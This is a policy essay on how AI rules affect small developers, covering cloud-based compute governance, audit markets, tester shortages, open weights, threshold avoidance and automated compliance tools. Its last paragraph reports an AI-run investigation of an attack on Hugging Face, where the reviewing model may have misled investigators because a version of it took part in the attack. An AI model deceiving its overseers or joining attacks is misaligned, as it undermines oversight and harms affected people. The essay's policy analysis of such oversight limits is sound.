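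Small developers mostly rent their chips, so a government could supervise them through the owners of the data centres. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) propose a scheme that would be compute governance in the strict sense. Cloud providers would help secure the models that customers train, keep records of heavy use, verify who the customers are and what their largest computing jobs involve, and cut off customers who break the rules.

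Much of it looks feasible. Providers' existing billing records and basic hardware readings are probably enough to distinguish a training run from everyday use of a model and to estimate how many operations the run used. Providers can't tell what data a customer trained on, or whether it ran a particular safety test, without access to its code and data.

Heim and colleagues expect little effect on competition because the checks would apply only to jobs costing tens to hundreds of millions of dollars. That is reasonable for the proposal as written, but providers could apply the checks more widely. A provider that risks a penalty for missing a forbidden run, but not for turning away an innocent customer, has a reason to start asking questions well below the legal threshold. Websites showed similar caution when they dropped small suppliers as the European privacy law took effect.

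Checking customers also costs money. Banks do comparable work against money laundering, and *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) cites an estimate of $61 billion a year for financial-crime compliance in the United States and Canada. Cloud providers would spend far less to check a few very large customers, but their costs would rise if they checked everyone.

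Some cloud providers compete with the startups they serve. Google develops its own models, Microsoft is a partner of OpenAI, and both Amazon and Google have ties to Anthropic. A startup might therefore have to explain its training plans to a rival or a rival's cloud provider. Heim and colleagues want the same rules to cover a company's use of its own data centres, which would remove part of the unfairness. How American startups would fare is unknown, because the governor vetoed SB 1047, which included identity checks, and the 2023 federal order called only for reports on foreign customers.

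Insurers and investors could also pass on requirements. Miles Brundage, the former OpenAI policy chief who founded AVERI, told Fortune that either might push AI companies into audits. *Frontier AI Auditing*, which Brundage wrote with contributors from several organisations that evaluate models, describes how this would work. If insurers stop covering AI harm by default, businesses that use AI will have a financial reason to prefer audited models, and developers will have to get audited to keep those customers.

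Brundage and colleagues admit that this pressure would not affect developers with little interest in business customers, such as Safe Superintelligence. A startup that depends on sales to hospitals would feel all of it, while a laboratory with billions from investors might feel none. They also define frontier systems broadly, including any general-purpose system no more than a year behind the best. A small company that distilled a leading model could meet that definition without coming near a compute threshold.

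### Too few testers

Evaluators are already struggling to keep up with the largest laboratories. Some told Axios for *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that they now get days instead of weeks with a model before its release. Testers often share one connection to the model and quickly reach its usage cap. Good tests are also expensive to build. The evaluation company EquiStamp calculated that to build a harder cybersecurity test, it would have to buy unpublished software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

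A queue for evaluation can grow quickly even when demand only slightly exceeds supply. If evaluators can examine two models a month and developers submit 2.5 on average, six models will be waiting after a year, and the next developer in line will face a three-month delay. A large company can sell its older models in the meantime, but a startup may have no other model to sell.

A deadline for the tester would limit the harm to small developers. Under one proposal, the Commerce Department's testing centre would evaluate every frontier model before release, but developers could go ahead if the centre ran out of time. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objected that this would make the requirement only as strong as the centre's staffing. That is a good objection on safety grounds, but a small developer would welcome the deadline. A more likely problem for small developers is that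 the centre would spend its time on famous models and leave theirs untested, which might put off cautious customers.

Two California laws signed in September 2026 may make auditors scarcer for a while. They set up a state register of AI auditors and a voluntary, state-approved tier of "independent verification organisations". According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, unregistered auditors may not carry out audits for compliance with state law from January 2029, although the governor has since brought some of the deadlines forward. Auditors also may not assign anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the same company within the past 12 months. This is a sensible protection, but it will rule out some of the best-qualified staff, because people in this small field often move between laboratories and evaluators.

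### Published weights

Duties to protect a model's weights fit poorly with developers who publish them, since published weights can't be kept secret. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the European code's safety chapter sets a minimum standard of risk management that goes "far beyond current industry practices" and includes securing the model. Under the code, the security commitment ends once the weights are public.

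Other duties are harder to avoid. A provider of a model with systemic risk must track serious incidents, but a developer that has published the weights cannot monitor how people use their copies or correct those copies. It depends on users to report problems.

A future law could restrict the publication of model weights. O'Keefe and Frazier sketch a bill that would fine anyone who exported a model's weights without permission if the model had taken more than, say, $10 million of compute and either made an untrained person 50% more likely to succeed in engineering a pathogen or halved the cost. Developers now test for that ability mainly with human experts. O'Keefe and Frazier note that a large firm could manage such a study, but a smaller one might find it prohibitive. Without a test result, the smaller firm could not export its weights.

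There is no good evidence that small developers are withholding weights because of existing rules. Europe's safety duties begin at 10^25 operations, a scale few small firms reach, and the White House testing framework excludes open-weight models. The rules most affect developers such as Meta that publish very large models.

### Stopping just short of a threshold

A developer just above a compute threshold can avoid duties by training with slightly less compute. By The Future Society's figures, evaluating a model trained with 10^25 operations costs about €621,000, or roughly 5% of the $14 million chip cost. A developer planning a run of 3 × 10^25 operations would not give up two thirds of its compute to save that much, but one planning 1.04 × 10^25 could cut 4% with little effect on the model.

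Some clustering just below 10^25 is therefore likely, with little loss of investment. Developers have more reason to stay below the threshold if they fear large fines as well as the cost of the work. *Red Teaming AI Policy* calls this "avoision", meaning conduct that follows the letter of the law while escaping as many of its requirements as possible.

Nobody has shown that AI developers keep training runs just below compute thresholds. Dharmapala could find companies bunching below the audit threshold because they reported their public float every year, but many AI developers don't publish their operation counts. Epoch AI's estimates from benchmark scores are far too coarse to reveal a cluster at 9.9 × 10^24 operations.

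### What small developers gain

An exempt developer benefits when its larger rivals have to comply. The cost of compliance is trivial for now, since €1.4 million will not slow a company that spends billions. Delay would help the exempt developer more. If Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days became law, smaller competitors would have two or three extra months to catch up with each new generation of models.

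Small firms can also learn from large developers' published safety frameworks how to test for dangerous capabilities, and copy the parts that suit them. Perault, who does not favor disclosure mandates, expects some companies to imitate the policy that Anthropic voluntarily published. Copying saves a startup the cost of inventing a method but not the cost of carrying it out, and a startup that copied promises it couldn't keep would be worse off than one that had promised less.

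A shared standard may help an unknown company more than a famous one. A hospital may buy from Google without a certificate or a signature on the European code, but it has little else to go on when judging an unfamiliar vendor. Certification seems to have helped Madagascar's lychee growers in this way, but no comparable study exists for AI vendors.

### Remedies and their limits

Legislators have mostly relied on tiers and thresholds. The revenue test that a16z prefers also exempts well-funded labs that have no products to sell. Thresholds that officials can adjust make long projects harder to plan.

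Tiers can also increase the depth of a duty in steps instead of imposing it in full at once. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends a basic audit for frontier developers generally and a more thorough one, with deeper access to confidential information, for those closest to the state of the art. This would make the increase in requirements at each threshold smaller. But even a basic audit has a minimum price, so the poorest firm in the lowest tier would still pay the largest share of its budget.

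Shared facilities let developers split the fixed cost of testing. If ten developers share a test built on ten software flaws at $100,000 each, each developer pays $100,000 instead of $1 million. According to a California Legislature analysis, CalCompute, the state's planned public computing cluster, is meant to support safety testing as well as research, but it still needs funding. Shared tests also become less useful over time. A Cisco scientist told Axios that when every model scores 95%, developers may be training on the test.

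California's new verification organisations are an attempt at opt-in private oversight. Senator McNerney's office, which sponsored one of the two laws, calls it a voluntary and flexible framework. Neither law requires developers to be audited, though Mondaq notes that an audit can help reduce their legal liability. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed both laws because they would add a Californian regime while national and international standards were still developing, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI supported both laws.

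Voluntary checklists are appealing because they let a small developer wait to buy an audit until a customer or a legal risk justifies one. But courts and customers may come to expect audits, and a developer that skipped one to save money will then look careless.

O'Keefe and Frazier, who usually disagree about AI regulation, propose that a duty begin only when software can do most of the compliance work at low cost. Under their sample clause, a law would take effect one month after the Secretary of Commerce determined that a tool could tell whether the law covered a given model, with false-positive and false-negative rates of at most 1% and a price of at most $10,000 per model. The tool would have to be available to every regulated firm on fair terms. The $10,000 would be 0.05% of the budget of the developer with $20 million. Thresholds try to limit compliance costs to rich firms, whereas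 this clause would cap the price of the test for every firm.

They acknowledge the weaknesses. Software can't guard a data centre or shorten a compulsory six-month wait. Dangerous models might arrive before the tool does, and the law would then have no effect when people most needed it. Someone could also use a tool that detects skill with pathogens to train a model to have that skill.

Even with a 1% error rate, most of the tool's flags could also be wrong. If five models in a thousand were dangerous, it would catch nearly all five and wrongly flag about ten others, so two thirds of the flagged models would be false alarms. The $10 million compute condition would exempt the smallest firms. For other developers, a person would have to recheck the flagged models, which is the expense the tool was supposed to remove.

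The Hugging Face investigation is an early trial of automated oversight. GPT-5.6 Sol read the records of about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages, which took six days instead of the planned two. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the report, called it a "slop-vestigation" because it relied so heavily on AI. The investigators couldn't rule out that the model had misled them, since a version of it had taken part in the attack. The investigation also cost 40 times O'Keefe and Frazier's price cap of $10,000. The comparison is a little unfair, because investigating an attack is harder than deciding whether a law covers a model, but a startup would still be unwise to budget only $10,000.
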